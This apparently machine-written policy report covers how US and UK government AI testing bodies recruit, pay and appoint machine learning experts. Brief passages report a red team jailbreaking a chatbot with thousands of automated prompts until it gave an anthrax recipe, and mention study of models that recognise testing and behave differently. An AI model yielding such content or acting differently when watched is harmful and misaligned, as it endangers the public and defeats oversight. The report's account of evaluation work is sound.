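# Recruiting machine learning experts into government AI monitoring roles

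## What government AI monitors do and who can do the work

Government AI monitors measure and track what advanced AI systems can do and what risks they pose. They test the systems themselves, so they need a working knowledge of machine learning, the techniques by which software learns from data instead of following hand-written rules. AI companies want the same people and can pay them far more. Many of Britain's government testers gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to take the job, The New York Times reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

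Two public bodies have the best-documented hiring records. The American one is a research unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science. It began in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a notice published that November, invited companies, universities and nonprofits to work with it. In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By autumn 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. This report uses CAISI, the name on the unit's published vacancies, throughout.

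CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It formally answers to the director of NIST, but Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three of CAISI's senior officials would soon answer to White House officials instead.

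The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which grew out of a government Frontier AI Taskforce. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and it took its present name in February 2025. AISI has £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI's website places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but that may be out of date, since the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) addressed the AI minister at the Cabinet Office and a differently named department.

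### Testing, interpreting and explaining

In this field, an evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, or what a determined user can get it to do. Testers start from a worry, such as a criminal using AI to break into a company, and turn it into tasks they can score. The *Cyber Security researcher* vacancy at the AI Security Institute (AISI) includes designing "CTF-style" challenges. In a capture the flag (CTF) challenge, the tester hides a string of text inside a deliberately insecure computer system, and an AI agent (a model that can run commands and use software by itself) passes if it breaks in and returns the string. A program can check the answer, so the team can repeat the task many times on each new model. Harder tests chain many steps together. One of AISI's is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. The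 New York Times reported in May 2026 that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much more quickly.

Red teaming, in which staff play the attacker, is less orderly. The newspaper's reporter watched four AISI experts ask a chatbot for help in making anthrax. When the chatbot refused, the team used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts and eventually got a detailed recipe. The same red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. It passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

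Government AI monitors also need people to write and maintain the software for this work. CAISI's Frontier Assessment team builds infrastructure for large evaluations with a quick turnaround, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. AISI maintains Inspect, a free evaluation framework that several other national institutes use.

Interpreting the results is a separate skill, and probably the harder one to hire for. When CAISI advertised for an AI research scientist in December 2025, the duties listed in NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* included evaluating the test methods themselves, namely red teaming, automated scoring and benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). A benchmark may not measure the ability its name suggests, in which case a high score means little. Similarly, a model may design a protein that looks excellent on a computer but does nothing in a laboratory. In its summer 2026 vacancy,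 *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for someone who can judge from published experiments, expert review and outside laboratory work whether a model's performance on a computer carries over to the laboratory. AISI also studies whether models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which would make a reassuring result hard to trust.

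None of this can happen before a model's release unless the developer agrees. Companies work with CAISI voluntarily, and one of its six teams, Partnerships, manages the agreements with them. AISI has no legal power to demand a model either. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the White House asked the leading companies in September 2026 to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and access returned after 17 days. Staff who deal with developers need tact and discretion as well as technical credibility, because a company that loses confidence in its testers can stop sharing.

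The last duty is telling officials what the tests found. CAISI's staff write reports, briefings and memos for the rest of the US government. These may now be most of their output, since the centre has stopped publishing its research. In its biology vacancy, AISI asks for someone who can draw conclusions that senior decision-makers can act on, and explain uncertainty to people from very different backgrounds "without blurring the bottom line".

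### Three kinds of expert

Research scientists and engineers design the experiments, write the code and run the models. AI companies compete most directly for these people.

Specialists in cyber security or biology know what a real attack or a real pathogen involves. AISI's cyber vacancy does not require a machine learning background. Candidates need experience in at least one area from a list that includes penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission) and finding software flaws for rewards. The person hired advises the machine learning scientists on how to interpret their results. The biology post is more demanding because it requires hands-on experience in both machine learning and computational biology, a combination few people have.

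Policy staff bring findings into government and remove obstacles to research. The AI Security Institute's *Strategy Lead* vacancy, from March 2026, includes advising ministers. It lists reform of the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's anti-hacking law, as a recent example of the problems the team resolves so that research can proceed. The institute's *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* vacancy is for someone who can follow what a study is doing and why "without being a researcher yourself". Neither post requires a technical degree. A quick grasp of technical material is enough, and for the Strategy Lead, deep knowledge of how Whitehall works matters at least as much.

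AISI recruits these groups in different ways, as its vacancies and the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page make plain.

| Kind of expert | Selection | Who can take the job | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research scientists and engineers | One or two skills assessments, such as a take-home coding test, and two to four interviews | Almost any nationality; AISI can sponsor visas | Base salary plus a "technical talent allowance" |
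| Cyber security and biology specialists | For the biology post, a take-home exercise in the subject and a technical interview about it, then interviews on behaviour and with senior leaders | As for scientists, but the biology post also requires Developed Vetting, which typically calls for about ten years' UK residence | The same |
| Policy staff | For the Strategy Lead, a two-page ministerial briefing and a structured interview on civil service "behaviours" | UK and Irish nationals, Commonwealth nationals with the right to work, and some others; no visa sponsorship for the Strategy Lead | An ordinary civil service pay band |

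The nationality rule in principle lets AISI hire a machine learning biologist from almost anywhere, but under the vetting rule few recent arrivals could take the biology post. CAISI's rule is simpler and narrower, requiring every employee to be a US citizen.

### Why a government needs testers of its own

Developers test their own models, but Sunak argued in The New York Times that "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework". Government testing also has a practical purpose, because developers decide which tests to run and which results to share. AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading models, so they rely largely on their own tests. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In-house staff can also work quickly. AISI released its findings on Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public because of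 its hacking ability, six days after Anthropic announced it in April 2026.

Contractors are a more serious alternative than the developers. The argument is that a government needs only a small core of experts, who can buy computing, specialist advice and extra staff as projects require. CAISI, with its $10 million, already does some of this. It has looked for companies to host and run open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), according to MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*. Experts can also work with CAISI as guest researchers or through nonprofit collaborations, without becoming federal employees, as Smith (2026) noted in *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Britain's AISI to help set the standards that private testing firms must meet, and the national accreditation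 service to certify the firms that meet them. Firms could then carry out more of the testing, particularly for critical infrastructure.

But a government that buys in this work still needs people who know what to buy and can judge its quality. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves call technical staff the AI Security Institute's "most critical asset". A vacancy for delivery staff at the institute shows some of the overhead. The postholder works with research leads to scope each project, runs the procurement, manages the contract, and weighs the quality of the result against the money and researchers' time it takes. Contracting out may also weaken independence. Certification would help testing firms win private contracts too, so a firm could end up assessing for the state a model whose developer is also its customer. The case for buying in hosting, laboratory work and occasional specialists looks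 sound, but it is much weaker for judging what a result means. It is still unclear how small the in-house team can safely be.

### Monitoring jobs and adoption jobs

Far more government jobs involve using AI than monitoring it. People in adoption jobs bring AI into public services, for instance by building a tool that sorts benefit claims or helping a department choose a chatbot. Monitoring draws on some of the same skills, but the work is quite different. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn AISI against "spearheading public sector deployment of AI" because it would overstretch its technical staff.

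Most published figures on government AI hiring mix people who monitor AI with people who help government use it. CAISI's research scientist was officially an "IT Specialist (AI)" in job series 2210, the federal category for information technology staff in general, so a count by job series would group that scientist with staff who install office software. The boundary is not always clear even inside the monitoring bodies. CAISI's Applied Systems team measures how much AI raises productivity in real workplaces, which also interests people who want to adopt the technology. AISI has advertised for a workplace technology engineer, who looks after the institute's own systems. An announcement of several thousand "AI hires" is therefore weak evidence that a government can test an advanced model.

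### From vacancy to appointment

The General Schedule (GS) is the standard US federal pay scale. It has grades from GS-1 to GS-15, and the law caps its pay. Some agencies have their own scales. CAISI's research scientist post, for example, used NIST's pay bands.

Agencies fill federal jobs in the competitive service by a standard procedure. They advertise the job, rate and rank applicants under common rules, and give preference to military veterans. Agencies may fill jobs in the excepted service without following that procedure. A hiring authority is the legal power to appoint someone by a particular procedure, and one agency may hold several. In Britain, the general rule is appointment on merit after fair and open competition, but the Civil Service Commission can allow exceptions.

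A security clearance is a government's finding, after an investigation, that a person may see classified information. The British call the process vetting. A tour of duty is a fixed period of government work, usually one or two years, by someone who expects to leave afterward. Some AISI staff use the phrase for their own jobs, and applicants for the cyber vacancy were asked to stay for at least 24 months.

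A hiring manager's first concern is pay, because an offer far below the market will draw few of the right applicants however well the rest goes. The manager then chooses a hiring authority, which determines how quickly the appointment can be made and how much competition it requires, before advertising the job and testing candidates. Details of the application matter too. For the CAISI post, reviewers would read only the first two pages of a résumé, which is awkward for scientists used to listing every paper. Security clearance follows the offer and can delay the start date. If permanent hiring looks too slow, a fellowship programme may be able to lend someone sooner, but the manager must then ask who is paying that person and whether private donors should be. Any shares the recruit holds in AI companies, and any promises of future jobs there, need to be dealt with before the recruit works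 on anything that affects those companies. If the appointment lasts two years, the manager also has to plan from the first day for what the recruit will leave behind.

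## Setting a salary that can compete with AI companies

In December 2025 CAISI advertised for an AI research scientist at $120,579 to $195,200 a year, according to NIST. Two months later, NIST's listing *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026) gave a range of $121,785 to $197,200 for a similar post. The top of each range is the federal ceiling, so CAISI managers cannot offer a higher ordinary salary, even to an ideal candidate. General Schedule pay may not exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, the separate scale for cabinet members and other senior appointees, and NIST's own pay scale has the same limit.

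### Measuring the gap

The nearest equivalent at an AI company is probably a job on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team. Its engineers build AI agents, design evaluations, run simulated attacks and explain the findings to policymakers. Anthropic pays $320,000 to $850,000 for this work, according to both *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* and *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*. The bottom of that range is 1.6 times the most CAISI can pay, and the top is more than four times CAISI's limit.

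The entry requirements make the comparison look worse for the government. Anthropic wants a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, while NIST required a record of peer-reviewed research for its February 2026 vacancy, even in the lower of the two pay bands. Location doesn't help CAISI either, since it was willing to base its December recruit in San Francisco, the only city where Anthropic hires for the red team.

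These figures cover salary alone. AI companies usually also give staff equity (shares or rights to shares), and governments have nothing equivalent to offer. Anthropic doesn't state an amount in its adverts, though it offers to match employees' donations of equity. Some AISI staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages, and even Anthropic's highest advertised salary is below $1 million, which suggests that equity can be worth more than salary. But the value of equity depends on what the company is worth when the employee can sell, so a single figure for "total pay" combines a known salary with an uncertain amount.

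*The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can't Attract & Keep It*, an essay by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, illustrates a starker pay gap with a fictitious candidate, Maya. She is a new graduate choosing between a Pentagon data science job at GS-7 that pays $55,000 and a job at a mid-tier technology firm that pays $145,000 plus equity and a signing bonus. GS-7 is an entry grade, far below the level at which CAISI hires research scientists, so the example has little bearing on them.

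It is plausible for junior staff, though. In March 2026 NIST advertised for a developer to work on testing and evaluating AI at $57,736 to $101,097 (*AI TEVV Developer Job in Gaithersburg, MD*, 2026). Some senior scientific posts have a higher maximum salary than CAISI's. A Navy vacancy listed by the research society Sigma Xi offered $186,207 to $228,000 for an AI scientist with a world-leading reputation.

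| Post | Annual salary | Equity |
|---|---|---|
| NIST developer, AI testing (March 2026) | $57,736–$101,097 | None |
| CAISI research scientist (February 2026) | $121,785–$197,200 | None |
| Navy senior AI scientist (spring 2026) | $186,207–$228,000 | None |
| Anthropic red team engineer (2026) | $320,000–$850,000 | Extra, amount unpublished |

Broader estimates of the gap are harder to use. General Schedule pay can differ from private salaries by as much as 66%, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *How Government Can Compete with Industry for Tech Talent*, but that figure covers many kinds of technology staff. *Compensation and Benefits for Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics (STEM) Workers*, by RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, reports a more basic problem, which is that the best data sets for the public and private sectors define and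 record income differently. Comparing two advertised jobs is cruder, but the reader can see what is being compared.

### What American agencies can add

NIST already has more freedom to set pay than agencies on the General Schedule. Its Alternative Personnel Management System replaces the grades with a few broad bands and ties raises to performance. CAISI's research scientist post spans bands IV and V. NIST's *Data Scientist (Workforce Analytics) Job in Gaithersburg, MD* (2026) shows that band IV ran from $121,785 to $187,093 in April 2026. In the Washington area, that range runs from the bottom of GS-13 to the top of GS-14. NIST can therefore start a strong candidate near the top of the band without justifying a higher grade. Band V requires a year's experience equivalent to GS-14, including designing and leading AI evaluation research. Pay in the bands still cannot exceed the federal ceiling.

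A special salary rate, which OPM must approve, raises pay across an occupation that agencies struggle to fill. The law lets OPM raise the minimum for a grade to as much as 30% above its normal maximum, but pay again cannot exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule. The Department of Veterans Affairs helped develop such a rate for its technology and cyber security staff, GovCIO Media & Research reported, and OPM approved it for jobs in the 2210 series. CAISI's research scientists are in that series, but a special rate would do little for them because their range already reaches level IV, though it could do more for junior staff.

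Most agencies can also pay a recruitment incentive, which is a bonus for taking a job that is hard to fill. Without outside approval, they can offer up to 25% of annual salary for each year the recruit agrees to serve, to a maximum of four years. A retention incentive, for an employee who would otherwise probably leave, has the same 25% limit. OPM can approve up to 50% in either case where the need is critical. But an employee's total pay in a calendar year generally may not exceed level I of the Executive Schedule, $253,100 in 2026, and the agency must hold any excess over to the next year. Under these rules, a scientist earning $197,200 who agreed to stay for two years could get an extra $49,300 in each. The total of $246,500 a year is still $73,500 less than Anthropic's lowest salary for a red team engineer.

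Student loan repayment is a smaller benefit. An agency may decide on its own to repay up to $10,000 a year of an employee's federal student loans, up to a total of $60,000. The employee must serve at least three years in return, so the benefit is poorly suited to a two-year tour of duty. It is worth most to someone like Maya, who took the company's offer partly because of her loans.

Critical position pay is the only option that comes anywhere near company salaries. An agency head applies to OPM, which consults the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. According to OPM's *Critical Position Pay*, the position must require expertise "of an extremely high level" and be critical to an important mission. The agency may pay only as much extra as it needs to recruit or keep an exceptionally well-qualified person. The law allows no more than 800 such positions across the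 government at any time.

OPM loosened the rules on critical position pay in 2026. The limit had been level II of the Executive Schedule in most cases and level I in exceptional circumstances, according to OPM's proposal in the Federal Register (2026). Since August 26, the date given in OPM's *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority*, level I has been the normal maximum. The statute (OpenJurist, *5 USC 5377*) requires the president's written approval for anything higher, and the new rule allows the director of OPM to give that approval, according to ModernAction's summary, *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026).

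OPM's *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026) acknowledges that even level I lags behind private pay for certain exceptional skills. Agencies may already pay one group, experts in critical minerals, well above that level. The limit for them is $400,000, according to FedManager's *Federal Agencies Get Green Light for $400K Pay*, which would fall within Anthropic's range. AI testers look eligible for critical position pay in principle, since OPM's examples of suitable fields include cyber security, information technology, data and research, as the federal employees' union NAGE noted. CAISI's two research scientist vacancies, which predate the new rule, do not mention it.

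A candidate might reasonably discount such an offer, because under the new rule an agency can reduce or end critical position pay and the employee has no right of appeal. CAISI's budget may also now limit its salaries more than the law does. Paying 25 scientists $400,000 each would use up its whole $10 million and leave nothing for computing.

### How Britain built its offer

AISI nearly doubles its technical salaries by adding a technical talent allowance to base pay, leaving the civil service pay scale unchanged. AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* explains that staff receive the allowance in the same paycheck as their base salary and can spend it as they like. AISI places these posts outside the government's usual pay framework for digital and data specialists, reasoning that they need deep technical expertise in frontier AI. The table uses the 2026 scale from AISI's *Expression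 of Interest*, with the employer's pension contribution calculated from that scale.

| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total salary | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,613 |
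| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,613 |

AISI's pension contribution, shown in the last column, is 28.97% of base salary, with nothing paid on the allowance. Someone at the top of Level 3 earns £75,000, made up of £39,850 in base salary and a £35,150 allowance, and receives a contribution of £11,545. If the contribution covered the whole £75,000, it would be £21,728. At Level 7 the difference is about £20,400 a year. The standard civil service scheme promises a retirement income in proportion to pensionable pay, so the allowance raises a recruit's current pay but not their pension. A good pension is one of the few ways in which the state usually beats private employers, and this design gives up about half of it. That may not matter to a 28-year-old who plans to stay two years, but it probably should to an experienced researcher considering a longer career in government.

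Applicants could easily miss this point. A research scientist vacancy that AISI posted earlier in 2026 used standard civil service wording, which gave the employer's pension contribution as £24,624 on a salary of £85,000. That is 28.97% of the full £85,000. The same rate applied to the base salary alone, which was then £42,495, gives £12,311.

AISI has since moved some money from the allowance to the base. The base was £35,720 for Level 3 in a 2025 vacancy on the jobs site Jobijoba, and £68,770 for Levels 6 and 7 in AISI's *Technical Engagement Lead*. Both figures then rose, and the allowance fell by the same amount in each case. A Level 3 employee gained about £1,200 a year in pension contributions but no extra cash. The maximum stayed at £145,000, so it fell after inflation.

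This is still good money by the standards of British public research. In October 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, offered £96,000 to £115,000 for the post of *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*. But at $1.30 to the pound, £145,000 is about $188,500, which is less than three-fifths of Anthropic's lowest red team salary in San Francisco and a little below CAISI's ceiling. Companies may well pay less in London, so the comparison with Anthropic is only a rough guide.

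The pay scale is most restrictive for senior staff. AISI pays the head of a whole research team a Level 6 salary (*Workstream Lead*), and promotion to Level 7 adds at most £20,000. AISI has looked for ways around this limit. In 2025 it said it would consider paying more than £145,000 for one post (*Research Director*), and in June 2026 it advertised for a new director at £100,000 to £162,500. The director post advertised in 2026 has no separate allowance, so the pension contribution applies to the full salary. A director on £145,000 would get almost twice the pension contribution of a Level 7 scientist with the same total pay.

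AISI still regards pay as unresolved. In 2026 it advertised for a pay and reward lead on a salary of £44,620, roughly the allowance a Level 5 scientist receives. The role covers the technical allowance, retention, complex senior pay cases and "non-standard reward approaches", which the advert describes as top priorities for the institute's director and chief technical officer. One measure of success is "improved clarity and momentum on senior pay and technical allowance issues".

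### How much pay matters

Private recruiters think pay matters a great deal. RAND interviewed a number of them, and ARI reports an emphatic consensus that the federal pay scale is insufficient. One said their company paid software engineers more than the law allows for anyone at GS-15 or in the Senior Executive Service, the government's top tier of career managers. These recruiters know the market, but they find candidates for companies, so they see little of the people who would turn a company down.

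AISI is the best evidence on the other side. It has hired its technical staff on the scale above, including senior researchers from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Its adverts emphasise the work more than the pay. They offer access to several companies' models before release, plenty of computing power, freedom from "product pressure" and opportunities to publish. The early access is unusual because someone at Anthropic sees Anthropic's next model early, but someone at AISI may see its rivals' models too. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, says on the careers page that it is "extremely motivating" to do technical work alongside policy and civil service experts, though employers choose their own testimonials. AISI's record shows that a government can fill a hundred technical posts at well below the top market rate, but nobody has published how many people turned it down.

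These attractions can also disappear. Early access depends on the companies' cooperation. CAISI listed research publications among the duties of its February 2026 vacancy but no longer publishes its research. For scientists who expect to return to a university or a company, the chance to publish is part of what makes a job attractive. Job security, which traditionally helped make up for a lower federal salary, also looks weak. According to the vacancy notice, a recruit may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person advances the public interest.

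Pay may affect each stage of recruitment differently, and the published evidence is thinnest for the application stage. A low advertised salary presumably deters some people from applying, but the employer never sees them. A large number of applicants is therefore poor evidence that the salary is adequate, since the people companies want most may not have applied.

A scientist who takes CAISI's maximum salary of $197,200 over Anthropic's minimum of $320,000 gives up $122,800 a year, or about $246,000 over two years, before equity. Conflict-of-interest rules may also force the recruit to sell shares, which for some people will cost more than the lower salary. But pay is rarely a candidate's only concern. In ARI's invented example, Maya applies for a government job despite its $55,000 salary, then takes a company's offer after waiting more than five weeks for a reply. The government might have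 recruited her at that salary if it had answered sooner.

The most useful evidence concerns retention. RAND's *DoD Cyber Excepted Service Labor Market Analysis* compared the pay of the Defense Department's civilian cyber staff with that of similar private-sector workers. The department paid more at hiring in every role examined, but private pay almost always overtook it over time. If AI testers follow the same pattern, an agency that raises only starting salaries will recruit people and then lose them as their outside offers grow. The parallel is loose, because these cyber staff were older than their private counterparts and less likely to have a degree, and no government outbids an AI company for a machine learning researcher at any stage. Still, it suggests that retention payments and room for advancement deserve as much attention as the first offer. AISI's scale gives scientists no room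 to advance beyond Level 7.

RAND's study of science and technology pay recommended interviewing and surveying these workers about what motivates them, because pay data alone could not explain how federal employers might compete. Nobody seems to have published such a study of AI testers. For now, it seems most likely that mission and access will persuade some very good people to take a large pay cut, particularly for a year or two, and that higher pay would let more people afford to do so.

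### Paying some colleagues more than others

Another objection to special pay is that it breeds resentment among colleagues who don't get it, and makes it harder to keep the people who get findings to ministers. AISI's pay and reward lead, who gets no allowance, earns £44,620. A Level 4 scientist, whose base salary is only £2,735 higher, earns £85,000 to £95,000 with the allowance. Policy staff, who also get no allowance, may work just as hard on the same project. The objection has a long history in the United States, where the federal system has traditionally put fairness between similar federal jobs ahead of matching market pay. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have described how an electrical engineer earned the same as a chemist, a mathematician or a lawyer in the same grade.

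Supporters of special pay reply that equal pay within a grade is not really equal treatment when the people in it have very different offers elsewhere. Nathan Tierney, then chief people officer for technology at the Department of Veterans Affairs, complained to GovCIO Media & Research that the General Schedule fails to distinguish positions with "hard-to-attain skills". An agency that refuses to pay more for those skills may end up with an empty post rather than a contented team on equal salaries, and its policy staff may have no findings to pass on.

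The reply is persuasive for a handful of exceptional hires, which is what the American limit of 800 positions allows. It is less persuasive at AISI, where about half of the roughly 200 staff are technical and the allowance is closer to a second pay scale than an exception. AISI can afford the allowance. If it averages £50,000, paying it to 100 people costs about £5 million a year, less than a tenth of AISI's budget. An allowance with published levels is also easier to defend to colleagues than a private deal, because everyone can see who qualifies and for how much, though AISI loses some of that advantage by negotiating senior cases one by one.

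## Choosing a legal route for the appointment

An agency that has settled on a salary still needs a legal power to appoint someone. In the United States, this power, called a hiring authority, determines how long the job can last, sometimes limits the pay, and lets the agency skip certain steps of the standard procedure. The choice of authority has a limited effect on speed. The average federal hire took 101 days in fiscal year 2024, according to OPM data reported by MeriTalk, and the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, found in its 2025 report *Building AI Surge Capacity* that even the expedited routes routinely take three to six months.

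### An ordinary appointment

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025), a briefing for Congress, sets out the standard steps. The first is now getting permission to hire. President Trump froze most civilian hiring in January 2025, and an executive order that October required each agency to set up a strategic hiring committee to approve every vacancy. Agencies using a faster hiring authority presumably still need this approval, since the order covers the filling of any post.

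The agency then needs a job analysis, which lists the job's tasks and the knowledge and skills they require. It can reuse an old analysis for a job that comes up often, but a position unlike any other in the agency needs a new one. An engineering job building tests for AI agents will often need a new analysis. The standard descriptions OPM is writing cover the most common federal occupations, so they won't help much here.

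Next, the agency posts the vacancy on USAJOBS, the federal jobs website. Regulations require the announcement to include 18 items. Under the Merit Hiring Plan, which the administration issued in May 2025, announcements at GS-5 and above must also include four essay questions. One is about how the applicant would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities.

When applications close, human resources staff check who is legally eligible and then who is qualified. For years they relied mainly on questionnaires in which applicants rated their own skills, often from 1 to 5. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) reports that 90% of competitive announcements open to the public used only a self-assessment and a résumé review by human resources. Under that system, a careful researcher who gave herself a three could rank below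 a weaker one who claimed a five. The Merit Hiring Plan stopped agencies from ranking people on self-assessments without OPM's permission and requires at least one technical or alternative assessment in each competitive hiring process. Some observers doubt that agencies can do all this, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Agencies now rank candidates under the "rule of many", which OPM finalized in September 2025. The agency sends the hiring manager the names of either all eligible applicants who meet a passing score it has set or a fixed number or percentage of eligible applicants. Veterans' preference affects the order. The manager interviews as many people as agency policy allows, chooses one and makes an offer.

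According to the Federation of American Scientists, an average of 55 of the 101 days pass between the request to hire and the candidate's acceptance, and the other 46 between acceptance and the first day of work. The Merit Hiring Plan sets a target of under 80 days for the whole process.

Some machine learning experts never apply for government jobs. Jennifer Anastasoff, who co-founded a nonprofit that helps government hire technologists, said in Government Executive's *Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts* that many of them want these jobs but don't understand the job descriptions or are put off by the long process. Others apply but fail the screening, because the person reading the résumé may not know which experience matters. The Institute for Law & AI found that hiring managers also often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate specialists quickly.

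The strongest candidates have other offers, so the wait probably drives away more of them than either of these does. Maya, the hypothetical graduate, took a company's offer after more than five weeks without a reply. At that point, the average federal hire is still about three weeks from accepting. In the 46 days after acceptance, the agency could also lose a candidate to a counteroffer from their current employer, after it has stopped looking for anyone else.

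Within the competitive system, agencies can share lists of people who have already qualified, so a manager doesn't need to start with a new announcement. In June, OPM's director told agency heads that 3,529 qualified candidates were available to hire immediately, 1,829 of them in technology (Kupor, 2026, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*). Hiring from these lists could save weeks for a general software post. A manager who needs someone to judge whether a benchmark measures what it should would still have to test for that skill separately.

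### Direct hire and term appointments

An agency with direct hire authority must still give public notice, but it can then appoint any qualified applicant without the usual rating, ranking and veterans' preference, according to OPM's *Direct Hire Authority*. OPM grants the authority for jobs with a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need.

Two of these grants are useful for hiring AI testers. OPM created one specifically for AI posts in a memo dated December 29, 2023. It covers IT specialists, computer scientists, computer engineers and program analysts until December 31, 2028, unless OPM ends it sooner, according to MeriTalk's *OPM authorizes direct hire authority for AI roles*. CAISI's research scientist is on that list because the post is officially an "IT Specialist (AI)". The other grant covers a range of scientific and technical posts from GS-11 to GS-15 and has the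 same end date, Government Executive (2024) reported. OPM added data science and operations research to it in 2023 to help agencies recruit for fields like AI, according to Federal Times' *OPM extends authority to make it easier to hire cyber AI candidates* (2023).

OPM issued the AI grant to carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute, still describes the grant as running through 2028. The brief also reports that agencies often use direct hire for technical AI jobs, and cites listings for an "AI Standards Architect" and a "Senior Cyber Offense Specialist".

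Direct hire is easy to overlook. Agencies used it in only about 30% of postings for AI and related jobs in the months after Biden's order, according to a task force report that Government Executive cited. The Federation of American Scientists reports that 26% of hiring managers in fiscal year 2024 did not know about the hiring flexibilities available to them. Direct hire saves time before the offer, but it does not shorten the 46 days between acceptance and the first day.

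A term appointment has a fixed end date. Agencies normally fill it by competition, so the fixed term alone doesn't make hiring faster, but they can use direct hire instead. Since 2023, agencies have been able to make some scientific and technical appointments for up to ten years, to staff long projects that are unlikely to become permanent. A term employee who wants to stay usually has to win another appointment. Agencies can also use direct hire to offer a permanent job from the start.

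### Schedule A and temporary experts

Schedule A is a list of exceptions for jobs where OPM considers competitive examination impracticable. Agencies using it don't have to rate and rank applicants under the competitive rules, but each exception has its own conditions. The table's terms for Schedule A and for experts come from the Institute for Law & AI.

| Route | Legal basis | Who qualifies | Longest stay | Pay limit |
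|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | 5 CFR part 337, subpart B | Any qualified applicant in a listed occupation | No limit | The agency's usual ceiling |
| Term appointment | 5 CFR part 316 | As for a permanent competitive post | 10 years in some scientific and technical posts | The agency's usual ceiling |
| Schedule A, critical need | 5 CFR 213.3102(i)(2) | Anyone who meets an urgent need | 30 days, renewable once | General Schedule |
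| Schedule A, university faculty | 5 CFR 213.3102(o) | Faculty with special qualifications | 130 working days a year | General Schedule |
| Schedule A, fellowships and exchanges | 5 CFR 213.3102(r) | People chosen through a programme with a limited applicant pool | 4 years | General Schedule |
| Expert or consultant | 5 U.S.C. 3109 and 5 CFR part 304 | Specialists from any employer | 2 years if working more than half-time; no limit if intermittent | Base pay of GS-15, step 10 (about $163,000 in 2025) |

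Most of the Schedule A routes are too short or too narrow for a full-time tester. A professor could spend a summer at CAISI under the faculty exception, and the critical need exception could cover an emergency. Another exception covers scientific experts whom an agency employs as temporary, intermittent consultants. The fellowship exception allows a longer stay, but it requires a programme to select the fellows. None of these appointments carries a right to a permanent job.

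OPM also allowed temporary Schedule A appointments for staff implementing Biden's AI order, as Government Executive's *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities for AI* (2024) reported. In a fact sheet that November, OPM (2024) described these appointments, too, as support for the order. A manager should not count on them now, because the order is no longer in effect.

Another exception lets agencies hire non-citizens when they cannot find qualified US citizens. It could matter a great deal in this field, because non-citizens earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American institutions awarded in 2022, according to a White House report that the Institute for Law & AI cites. But CAISI requires all its employees to be citizens, so it cannot use the exception.

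Agencies can hire experts and consultants from anywhere, including AI companies. An expert may also waive the federal salary and keep one from an outside employer, which raises questions about loyalty. But regulations bar these experts from doing the work of the agency's regular employees or filling in during staff shortages. They may lead a project but not supervise federal staff. CAISI's regular employees test AI models, so it could hardly use this authority to hire another tester. The authority would suit, for example, a virologist who reviews a set of biology questions for a few weeks. The pay limit for these experts is also well below the limit for CAISI's own research scientists.

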